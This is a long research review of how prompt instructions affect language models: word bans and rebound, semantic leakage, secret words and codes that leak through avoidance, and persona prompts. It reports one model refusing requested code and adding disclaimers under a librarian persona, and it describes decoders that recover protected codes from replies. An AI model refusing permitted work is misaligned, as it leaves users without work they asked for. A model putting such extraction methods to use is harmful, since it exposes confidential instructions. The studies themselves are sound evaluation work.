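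Gemini's failure was also easier to notice, because one picture of a Black Nazi soldier is visibly wrong, while a single 42 looks fine. Users found such pictures within weeks. But the Gemini evidence consists of published examples and the company's explanation, with no figures for how often the errors occurred, while Jang and colleagues counted failures under controlled conditions.

Any standing instruction to vary answers applies to every request, so it risks repeating Gemini's mistake. Misaki and Akiba's prompt for open-ended tasks therefore asks for a diverse answer only if the task allows many answers. The model still has to judge which tasks do, and the researchers warn that their method could distract it on questions with a single correct answer. A developer who adds such an instruction should test it on both specific and open-ended requests, and repeat the open-ended ones many times.

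## Telling a model not to use a word

When a prompt ruled out GPT-4o's favourite random number, the model often settled on another one. Similarly, a model told not to use a word can overuse one substitute, or it can use the banned word anyway. If the word had probability P0 before the ban, the smallest change to the model's output distribution that satisfies the ban is −log2(1 − P0) bits. This is 0.15 bits for a word with a 10 per cent chance, 1 bit at 50 per cent and 6.6 bits at 99 per cent, so banning the obvious answer requires a much larger change than banning a rare one.

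### How likely the word was before the ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how a forbidden word's starting probability affects whether a model avoids it. The revised version of the paper covers one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2,500 prompts that each have an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". The prompts include idioms, facts, everyday knowledge and surreal sentences. One version of each prompt asked for exactly one English word. The other added an instruction not to use the obvious word, and Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with that instruction, 40,000 in all.

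Semantic pressure, written P0, is the probability that the answer begins with the target word when nothing forbids it. The calculation adds up the word's spellings with different capitals and counts only complete words, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". A logistic curve fitted to the 40,000 answers gives the chance that the banned word appears:

```
P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0),     where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
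```

The chance is 5 per cent at P0 = 0 (z = −2.95), 17 per cent at P0 = 0.5 (z = −1.57) and 45 per cent at P0 = 1 (z = −0.19). The observed rates were similar, at 5 per cent of answers for pressures below 0.2 and 44 per cent for pressures of 0.8 or more. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

This is a hard test because the answer must be one word, and no other single word correctly names the capital of France. The model must either break the ban or give a wrong or evasive answer.

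### Where the ban takes effect

Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the hidden state, a list of numbers that the model converts into word probabilities after the last layer. Rana applied the same conversion after every layer to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

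Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the banned word. Up to layer 21, the word's probability stayed near zero with or without the ban. Successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27. Among prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the ban was 0.94 for the failures and 0.93 for the successes. With the ban, it was 0.86 for the failures and 0.22 for the successes. Since the two groups were almost equal without the ban, pressure alone can't explain why the ban worked in one and not the other.

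In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the banned word's score, which the model turns into a probability, by 12.4 when the model failed to avoid the word and by 9.7 when it succeeded. Attention lowered the score, but by less in failures (0.8) than in successes (1.2).

To test for cause and effect, Rana copied the hidden state at the answer position from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing, because later layers could still access the instruction elsewhere in the prompt. When the model obeyed the ban, copying at layer 25 or earlier raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07, while copying at layer 26 raised it by 0.24. Copying after layer 27 raised it by 0.38, but that just reproduces the answer without the ban. Most of the suppression therefore happened in the last two layers.

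In failures, copying lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, at layer 24. The ban had made the word more likely. This result is less typical than it seems, because Rana spread the failures tested here across all levels of pressure, while 70 per cent of the failures in the full set had high pressure.

### Too little suppression, or priming

A ban can fail because it lowers the word's probability too little, or because naming the word makes the word more likely, an effect known as priming. Rana looked for signs of each cause in the 624 failures and checked how often the same signs appeared in the 1,876 successes.

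| Sign | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| The ban raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| More attention to the banned word than to "Do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% |

In the remaining 32.9 per cent of failures, the ban lowered the probability by 0.1 or less. Weak or nearly absent suppression therefore accounts for almost three quarters of the failures, and priming for the rest. The probability rose in about 410 prompts, and the model broke the ban in 170 of them (41 per cent), compared with 22 per cent of the other prompts.

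The figure for successes weakens the case that heavy attention to the banned word is evidence of priming. The paper's first version sorted failures into types without checking the successes. A model has to read the banned word to avoid it, so attention to the word is consistent with both obedience and failure. Attention shows where information comes from, but not whether that information raises or lowers the word's probability.

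Priming was the typical failure at low pressure. When pressure was below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures and lowered it by 0.02 in the 942 successes. Across both groups, the average change was a rise of less than 0.01. Banning a word that the model was unlikely to use therefore had almost no effect on average, but it occasionally made the word much more likely. Part of the contrast between failures and successes comes from how failure is defined, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the word ended up likely.

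### Ironic rebound in people and in models

The idea that a ban can backfire comes from psychology. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear and to report whenever they did. An increase in a thought caused by trying to suppress it is called ironic rebound. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Niczyporuk (2025) reviews the later research and finds that people usually think of the bear less while suppressing it, unless another task takes up their attention. Many studies found that people thought of the bear more afterwards, but many others did not, and one meta-analysis found that the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for signs of publication bias.

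In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) told chatbots to avoid a topic in conversations that tended to lead to it. OpenHermes-7B, an open model, raised the topic in 33 per cent of replies without the instruction and 36 per cent with it. For GPT-4, the instruction cut the rate from 33 to 13 per cent. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train OpenHermes to prefer rewritten replies that left the forbidden topic out. After that, the instruction cut its rate from 34 to 17 per cent, so its earlier failure was at least partly due to a gap in its training.

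Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a much more general rebound in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They used 5,000 prompts, each containing a topic, an instruction not to mention a related word, and up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. They measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. In all but GPT-OSS-20B, the word was clearly more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest distracting texts.

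This comparison can't show that the ban caused the increase, because the ban is in the prompt both times. A word is generally more likely to recur just after a mention than a thousand tokens later, so an instruction to mention sheep might produce the same pattern as an instruction not to. Also, at least five of the nine models were base models, which we can't expect to obey a ban.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, made the missing comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models. They trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in the hidden state. The signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when it banned the concept, and much weaker when it left the concept out. (The replies also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than replies to a prompt without it, a kind of influence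 that the next section covers.)

Anthropic's models show a similar order. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) had Claude models copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. In most of them, the word's signal was weaker after "don't think about" than after "think about", but still above the baseline. By the final layer, the signal had returned to baseline in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Claude 3 models.

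Mann and colleagues also disagree with Rana about the mechanism. They disabled the attention heads (the parallel units in each attention layer) of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. About 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. The heads that amplified it most were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, and those beyond layer 20 had little effect. In Rana's account, the outcome depends on the last six of 28 layers, where attention suppresses the banned word and the feed-forward networks promote it.

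The difference in methods may explain some of this conflict. Disabling a head removes everything that later layers would have done with its output, whereas Rana's scores count only what each part adds directly to the final result. A head in the middle of the network could copy information about the banned word, and a late feed-forward network could use that information to make the word more likely. Mann and colleagues tested only attention heads, so their experiment would have missed the second step. Running both methods on the same model would show whether the accounts are compatible.

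### Longer answers and other wordings

Models follow a word ban more reliably when they can phrase things differently. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested models in Italian on Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using any of the related words on a list. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words and their relatives in 34 per cent of its descriptions when it was not given the list, and in 91.2 per cent when it was. GPT-OSS-20B reached 72.2 per cent when it answered directly and 97.4 per cent when it reasoned first.

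Following the instruction may have made the descriptions less useful. People guessed the word from 23 per cent of the descriptions when models were told to avoid the forbidden words, compared with 38 per cent when software blocked those words. Candussio and colleagues think the instruction made the models overcautious and their descriptions sparse. The comparison uses about 160 guesses, split among several methods, so chance could explain part of the gap.

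An instruction not to use a word can fail for reasons other than its negative wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared different phrasings of instructions that set an exact count. One negative phrasing lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points, but another that used "avoid" barely lowered it. A positive phrasing that named its target late in the sentence lowered compliance by 18.2 points.

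### What replaces a banned name

When a model is told not to use a word, that word's probability shifts to other words, as fiction shows. Models reuse a small stock of character names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found at least one of 11 words, including Elias, Mara and Elara, in 88.3 per cent of 20,000 stories by four models. These words are uncommon in published literature, and the researchers traced them to preference-training data.

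Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested ways to stop models reusing the same character names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. They split this probability into matches on the model's usual names and matches on all other names. A name counted as usual if at least 2 per cent of the model's characters had it before any instruction. They also checked how many names appear in official registers of real people.

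| Method | Matches on usual names | Matches on other names | Real names, English | Real names, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.0% | about 0.3% | 52% | 43% |
| Ban on the model's 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% | 9% |
| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% | 21% |
| Choice among proposed names, with a tally | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% | 42% |

The ban nearly eliminated matches on the usual names, but matches on other names rose almost fivefold. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, used the name Hemlock 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. Their figures show that the new names were less concentrated than the old ones, although they write that both were equally concentrated. The most common name fell from over 20 per cent of characters to 8 per cent, and all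 matches together fell from 7.3 to 1.6 per cent.

Other names would become more common even if a model made the smallest change that satisfies the ban. If the 20 banned names had covered half of all characters, deleting them and scaling up the rest would double the share of every other name. The probability that two randomly chosen characters share one of those other names would then quadruple, from about 0.3 to about 1.1 per cent. Much of the observed 1.4 per cent could therefore come simply from deleting the banned names.

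Llama 3.3 70B shows a clearer side effect. Without a list of banned names, it gave characters proper names in only 12 per cent of its stories. The list apparently prompted it to name characters more often, and it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. Its probability of a match rose from 2.8 to 8.1 per cent.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Matches became more common in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase was within the range of chance. The paper did not test Rana's advice to describe what is off limits without naming the word, but here only the instruction that listed the names removed them. The tasks differ, though, because a story offers thousands of acceptable names and a question about a capital offers one acceptable word. Developers still sometimes ban particular words in standing instructions, and a later section covers one such case,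 a ban on goblins in a coding tool.

### Taking the choice out of the prompt

The method that worked best, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming, moves the final choice of names from the model to a program:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names, each with a probability, as in verbalized sampling.
3. The program rejects any set containing a name that makes up 2 per cent or more of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current batch.
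4. It inserts the most probable remaining set and adds those names to its tally.

Placeholders alone were not enough, as Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models when the model simply filled them in afterwards. Choosing at random among the five proposed sets, in proportion to their stated probabilities, cut matches from 7.3 to 0.8 per cent, and the strict rule with the tally cut them to 0.4 per cent. The tally adds a record of the other stories, which no single prompt contains. Without it, 9 to 12 per cent of the characters were named Elara throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B.

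Speculative naming uses 3.3 times as many tokens as generating a story the ordinary way. It also makes names rarer than they are in human fiction, where writers reuse common ones. Three readers, one of them an author of the study, judged which story in each of 12 pairs had more natural names. They preferred the story with speculative naming in six pairs and the ordinary story in two, and the other four were ties. This sample is too small to establish a preference.

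People who run a model themselves can enforce a ban while it generates text. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built software that waits until a banned phrase is complete, goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and samples again. It suppressed lists of up to 8,000 patterns without lowering the scores for writing quality, but it cut generation speed by 69 to 96 per cent. They also trained a version of Gemma to avoid such phrases without the software. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that this version dropped the names on its list but used other names more often, so displacement also occurs when a ban is trained into the model.

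Changing the names in a model's stories does not make the plots more varied. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared whole narratives by ten models with stories people wrote from the same Reddit prompts. The models' stories were much more alike than the human ones, and neither negative prompts nor changes in temperature made much difference.

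## Secret and irrelevant words that shape a story

A language model can leave a word out of a text and still write about its subject. Claude Opus 4.6, told to keep the word "lighthouse" secret, wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Words that are irrelevant to the request can shape an answer in the same way, even when the model hasn't been told to avoid them.

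### A taste for yellow and a job on a school bus

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this effect semantic leakage. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". It gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas. A word can even influence the output through a meaning it doesn't have in the prompt. After a sentence about a woman giving a project the green light, GPT-3.5 described an envelope as bright green.

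The researchers wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control, such as "His favorite food is", that left out the irrelevant concept. The leak rate is the share of pairs in which the answer to the full prompt is closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control, with ties counting as half. If the concept had no effect, the rate would be 50 per cent. The 13 GPT and Llama models scored between 61 and 86 per cent, depending on the model and which of three similarity measures was used. When two people made the same comparisons without knowing the purpose, the largest Llama 3 model scored 67 per cent.

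The rate would reach 75 per cent if the concept shaped only half the answers, because a concept with no effect still wins half the comparisons by chance. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than their base versions, and Gonen and colleagues suspect this is because post-training rewards answers that seem specific. Leakage also occurred in longer texts. A story about a child named Coral took place in a seaside town full of shells, and a request for a recipe for a blue pan produced blueberry pancakes.

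An irrelevant detail can shape what a model writes about one person even when the detail describes another. People usually mention a fact for a reason, so a model might use the school bus driver's love of yellow as a clue to his character. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation by giving the taste to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still scored above 50 per cent, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person, so the effect doesn't require a profile of one person. The model may still be predicting text that fits the neighbouring sentence, since neighbouring sentences are related in most of the text it learned from.

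The same tendency affects guesses about gender. When an unnamed person merely came across something stereotypically female, for instance by walking past a flower shop, the models called the person female in 34.8 per cent of answers, compared with 14.2 per cent in the control prompts.

Studies disagree on how model size affects leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the smallest generally leaked least. It tended to continue a sentence in the same way whatever came before, so a woman saw a tree in the yard whether her house was black, green, brown or orange. The 3-billion model often leaked most, partly because it repeated the concept word. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) instead found that larger Llama base models leaked less, with the rate falling from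 83 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 69 per cent at 8 billion. This study used different irrelevant material, including whole sentences such as "I lost my keys on the way here". Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information did not consistently reduce the influence of such a sentence's mood.

Chatbots with a memory feature typically put stored facts about the user into the prompt of each new conversation, which creates many chances for those facts to affect unrelated answers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 sets of stored facts, each paired with a question that did not call for them. The median model used the facts inappropriately in at least one of three answers in 53 per cent of cases. The rate was 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 91 per cent for a reasoning version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for cases that cause failures, so the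 rates should be lower in ordinary conversations. Telling models to ignore the facts by default reduced the problem, but it also reduced useful personalisation.

### A secret word and two stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, studied what happens when the prompt declares a word secret. They used 15 words, among them "violin", "patience" and "invoice", and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs under five conditions:

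- **Not suppressed:** the prompt gives the model a word and doesn't mention secrecy.
- **Don't reveal:** the model must not mention the word, refer to it or hint at it.
- **No secret:** the prompt contains no special word.
- **Actively hide:** the model must write about something unrelated and avoid any themes, imagery or word choices that could be associated with the word.
- **Decoy:** the model must not mention the secret word and should focus on a second word instead.

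In the two-story discrimination test, the same model reads two stories that it wrote with different secret words and picks the one written with a given word, so chance is 50 per cent. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and asking about both words in both orders gives 420 trials. Using both orders matters because, in tests with a single order, DeepSeek picked the first story 76 per cent of the time. In a separate test, the reader had up to 20 guesses to name the word.

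| Model | "Don't reveal" | "Actively hide" | "Actively hide", reader looks for avoidance | Word named under "don't reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 38.8% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 59.5% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 48.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 34.3% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.8% | 1 of 30 |
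| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | – | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 1 of 30 |

No story contained its secret word, so the problem was not literal violations of word bans, which the previous section covered. The request for secrecy helped most of the models. Without it, four of the five main models scored 97 to 100 per cent. Opus scored 78 per cent with or without it.

Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, but the evidence is weaker for two of them. Their significance tests treat the 420 answers as independent, although each score comes from only 15 stories. If the stories carried no trace of their words, each word's score would depend on how one story happened to compare with the other 14, and a model's average would typically fall within 8 points of 50 by chance. Scores near 79 or 25 are far outside that range, but 42 and 45 are within it. GPT-5.4 also scored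 41 and 33 per cent with two other sets of words, so its tendency to score below 50 may still be real.

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that banning a concept cut explicit mentions of it from 10 per cent of replies to none, but moved replies slightly closer to it in meaning, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

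### Why a score below chance carries information

A reader who picks the wrong story three times in four is as useful as one who picks the right story three times in four, because anyone who knows this can reverse the answers. Only a score of 50 per cent is uninformative. If both stories are equally likely to be the right one and the reader errs equally often in each direction, the information in one answer, in bits, depends on the accuracy a:

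```
information  =  1 + a log2(a) + (1 − a) log2(1 − a)
```

This gives 0.26 bits for Llama's 79.3 per cent and 0.19 bits for Opus's 25 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the stricter instruction to hide the word raised the figure from 0.02 bits to 0.57, so the stories revealed more about the word.

However, a reader can reverse the answers only by knowing that the writer was avoiding the word. A reader told to look for conspicuous absences scored above 50 per cent for Opus and Grok but not for the other models tested. The stricter instruction also made the word much harder to guess outright. Across the seven models, readers named the word in 45 of 210 attempts under "don't reveal" and in 2 of 210 under "actively hide".

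DeepSeek's 47.5 per cent could mean that its stories were neutral, or that some moved towards their words and others moved away, and the two effects cancelled out in the average.

### How much avoidance the instruction asked for

"Actively hide" asks the model to stay away from the word's themes, so part of the shift is the requested change. The smallest change that satisfies the request would only delete the stories associated with the word. Let t be the share of ordinary stories that this deletes. The reader compares the remaining kind of story with one by a writer who was avoiding a different word. With probability t, that other story belongs to the deleted group, and a perfect reader wrongly picks it. Otherwise the reader is right half the time:

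```
accuracy after the smallest change  =  (1 − t) / 2
```

A score of 25 per cent therefore requires t to be at least one half, and GPT-5.4's 8.8 per cent requires at least 0.82. Half of all ordinary stories can hardly be about brackets or invoices, but the instruction rules out anything that "could be associated" with the word, which might well exclude half of all stories when the word is "patience" or "freedom". The averages suggest an excess but don't show its size.

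Individual stories are clearer evidence. When told to hide the word "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall, drives at over ninety and smashes a desk to pieces. A quiet story about a bakery might have been too close to patience, but one about tax law or a lost dog would have met the instruction. Nobody asked Opus to write about the opposite theme, and doing so arguably broke the instruction, because impatience is not "completely unrelated" to patience.

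Sonnet's stories show another side effect, a recurring setting. When told to "actively hide" the secret word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories mainly in a lighthouse, including those with the secrets "violin", "copper" and "entropy". Several opened in nearly the same way, with a woman called Mara climbing the stairs of a long-dark lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", Sonnet set the story in a hospital waiting room, so a reader of the other stories could have identified the secret from the missing lighthouse. We don't have a count for Sonnet's stories with no secret, so we can't tell how much of this repetition the instruction caused.

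### Size, task, position and a decoy

Larger models scored higher under the "don't reveal" instruction. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion model reached 84 per cent. Gemma 3 rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion to 83 or 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. These scores may reflect how well the models read as well as how they write, because each model normally reads its own stories. The choice of reader affects the score, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek itself did so 78 per cent of the time. Using the same strong reader for every model size would separate reading from writing.

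How often the text revealed the secret word also depended on the type of text. Jokes of three or four paragraphs revealed it about as often as stories for Sonnet (72 per cent), but less often for Llama (57 per cent). For five-paragraph essays, only Llama's result was well above chance, at 71 per cent. Holtzman and West argue that a story requires many small decisions, such as where to set it and what the hero does for a living. Tuned models add little randomness, so a prominent word in the prompt can influence many of these decisions.

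Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised the score of all five main models. DeepSeek went from 78 to 94 per cent and Sonnet from 71 to 87, but Opus gained only about one point.

A decoy word drew some influence away from the secret in every main model except Sonnet. For Llama, the rate at which readers identified the secret fell to 51 per cent, while they identified the decoy 71 per cent of the time. In 75 guessing trials, the reader named the secret 12 times, the decoy 9 times and never both. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a story follows one concept at a time, but it is weak evidence, because independent successes would coincide only once or twice in 75 trials.

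### Why a stock joke hides its word

Short jokes scored between 46 and 55 per cent. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus wrote the same joke, that scientists don't trust atoms "because they make up everything". If a model writes the same joke for every secret, reading it doesn't help anyone guess the secret. More generally, a text can't reveal more bits about the secret than the entropy of the texts the model might write, which is zero if the model always writes the same joke. Smilga's smallest model leaked little for a similar reason, since the woman in its stories saw the same tree beside every house.

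Opus told two jokes, one about atoms and one about a library. It told the library joke for the other four secrets and for all 15 prompts with no secret. The atoms joke appeared only when the prompt contained a secret. The added instruction therefore changed which joke Opus told, even though the atoms joke has nothing to do with violins or justice. Someone who knew Opus's habits could have inferred from the atoms joke that there was a secret, although the discrimination test found nothing.

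### Numbers that go missing

A model can also reveal a secret number by avoiding it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret code and told them to keep it private. They then made harmless requests, such as one for 20 random numbers, and trained small language models to infer the code from the replies. They measured the share of codes recovered in full, the share of digits recovered, and the remaining uncertainty in bits.

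They recovered every two-digit code in their test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Opus they also recovered 82 per cent of four-digit codes, where a random guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. These are the best results across many kinds of request and several decoding methods. The outputs of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano contained no detectable information about codes of four or more digits.

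The proposed cause is that models avoid writing the protected number even where it would be harmless:

```
suppression  =  1 − (how often the model writes the number) / (how often chance would produce it)
```

A score of 1 means the model never writes the number, and 0 means it writes the number as often as expected by chance. Any given two-digit number would be missing from 500 random ones less than 1 per cent of the time, so its absence is easy to notice. The rank correlation between suppression and leakage across the eight models was 0.95, mainly because of the difference between models that leaked and models that did not.

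A better test included other numbers in the same prompt without an instruction to protect them. The decoder recovered these no more often than chance, so the leak came from the instruction to protect a number, not from the number's presence in the prompt. Story words, by contrast, shaped the text most when the prompt did not ask for secrecy.

Stronger wording often made the leak worse. With a long formal policy, the decoder recovered 64 per cent of the digits of Opus's two-digit codes, compared with 5 per cent for a one-line request. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The formal policy forbids the model from ever outputting the number, so a model that leaves it out of a random list is following the instruction. The standard instruction only says not to reveal the code or hint at it. A code that appears by chance among 20 random numbers would not be revealed, so leaving it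 out is a side effect of that instruction.

Replies to open-ended requests, such as one for a creative paragraph, revealed almost nothing about two-digit codes, perhaps because a number suggests no setting or plot. But codes can leave traces other than missing numbers. In a test with one-digit codes and 178 real user requests, Fairoze and colleagues removed every digit from the replies before decoding them. The decoder still identified Opus's code in 61 per cent of 80 trials, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

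## Assigning the model a persona

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a given kind of person. It usually names an identity without specifying how the model should behave. For example, "You are a senior software engineer" doesn't specify how long the code should be or what to do with a question about tax, so the model has to fill in the rest. Companies use personas to give a product a character, such as ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, and researchers use demographic profiles to imitate survey samples. Later sections cover both uses. This section covers personas that changed how well a model did its task, or whether it did the task at all.

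### A librarian who declined to write code

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave twelve programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some tasks were to tidy up or debug existing code, and others were to write a new program. Each came with automated tests and asked for a complete block of code. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data. They ran every task five times on each model under each of four system prompts, which gave 480 replies.

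One system prompt was neutral. The others were biographies, each several paragraphs long. Maya is a senior engineer who likes well-structured code, Ron is a minimalist engineer from small startups, and Linnea is a research librarian. The researchers included Linnea to control for prompt length. Her biography doesn't mention programming or declining requests.

| System prompt | Opus 4.8: tests passed | Opus 4.8: length | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length |
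|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92.2% | – | 96.8% | – |
| Maya | 86.9% | +16% | 95.7% | −3% |
| Ron | 89.7% | −30% | 96.0% | −25% |
| Linnea | 67.1% | −20% | 94.5% | −9% |

When assigned the persona of Linnea, a research librarian, Opus included a disclaimer in 55 of 60 replies, such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve replies contained no code. In one of them, Opus told the user they had the wrong desk and offered to find three books and a database tutorial. None of GPT-5.5's 59 usable replies included a disclaimer or left out the code.

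All 12 replies without code came from three of the four tasks that called for a new program, and on two of those Opus declined every time. It never declined to repair or tidy existing code. Replies without code scored zero, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in tests passed. The disclaimers themselves seem to have lowered the share of tests passed only slightly. The 43 replies with both a disclaimer and code passed about 83 per cent of the tests, compared with 87 per cent for the five replies without a disclaimer.

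Every prompt explicitly asked for a code block, and nothing in the librarian's biography overrode that request, so Opus was not simply obeying the persona when it declined, although a real librarian might well decline. Ron's effect is harder to interpret because his biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. Both models may just have followed that sentence.

Salomon and colleagues decided to count disclaimers and refusals only after seeing the replies. Their registered analysis found that personas affected the two models differently, but for correctness this result did not hold under a stricter check that allowed for differences between the twelve tasks. The disclaimers are stronger evidence because they appeared in most of Opus's replies on every task, though they come from a single persona outside engineering. The study also can't show whether a persona improves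 code, because both models passed nearly all the tests without one.

### Experts, names and favourite colours

Harder questions leave room for a persona to help. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, first set out what a persona ought to do to accuracy:

- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model without a persona.
- Irrelevant attributes, such as a name, should make no difference.
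- Relevant attributes, such as education, should change accuracy in the expected order.

One study tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks covering facts, logic and mathematics. Models given an expert persona did not perform detectably worse than they did without one in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, but often the persona made no detectable difference.

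The models did worse on the second standard. The researchers gave them one of twelve names, or a line such as "Your favorite color is green", and compared the worst result in each group with the result without a persona. The difference was detectable in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. It was usually a drop in performance, of almost 30 percentage points in the largest cases. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

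Taking the worst result exaggerates the problem, because some losses occur by chance. If each of six colours independently had a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur in 14 per cent of tasks, and with twelve names in 26 per cent. Chance may therefore explain the lowest rates in the study, but 59 per cent is far above chance. A regression that estimated average rather than worst effects also found that names and colours lowered accuracy.

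On the third standard, accuracy mostly moved in the right direction, but only slightly. It rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points for each step up in the persona's education, 0.2 for each step closer to the task's subject, and 0.8 for each step towards a narrower specialism.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies. One spelled out the standards in the prompt, another had the model answer without the persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined the two. All three made the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, more robust to irrelevant details without losing the benefit of expertise. Taken together across all nine models, however, they did not improve robustness, and they weakened the expert personas. Answering first without the persona also tended to blur the differences between personas, such as educated and uneducated ones, though this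 doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers. The blurring probably occurred because the model stayed close to its first answer.

### Which effects carry over

A developer who has measured a persona's effects would like to know whether they will hold elsewhere. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied 57 attributes in seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing each base model with its post-trained version. Every question offered two options, A and B. The effect of an attribute was the change in the log odds of A when one detail of the persona changed, for instance from low to high tolerance of risk. They described what training did to an effect by a multiplier, the gain:

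```
effect after training  ≈  gain × effect before training
```

If a higher tolerance of risk raised the log odds by 0.4 before training and 0.8 after it, the gain is 2. The simplest rule uses one gain for everything, as if training scaled the effects of all personas by the same factor. A richer rule gives each attribute a separate gain for each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements).

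The richer rule, fitted on 181 questions, predicted 45 new ones better than the simple rule in six of the seven models, though the evidence was strong only for OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5. Training had therefore changed some persona effects more than others. In OLMo 3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. Even in OLMo 3, the richer rule improved prediction by only about 3 per cent of the total squared effect.

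| What changed | Did the earlier pattern of gains still help? |
|---|---|
| The questions, within the same three types | Yes in six of seven models, clearly in two |
| The model | No: with only its overall strength adjusted, it did worse than a single gain in 40 of 42 pairings |
| The wording of the prompt | Less than a newly fitted pattern in all six models tested |
| Only the worked examples in the prompt | Yes in four of six models |
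| The country mentioned in the prompt | Yes in five models, for 16 psychological attributes |

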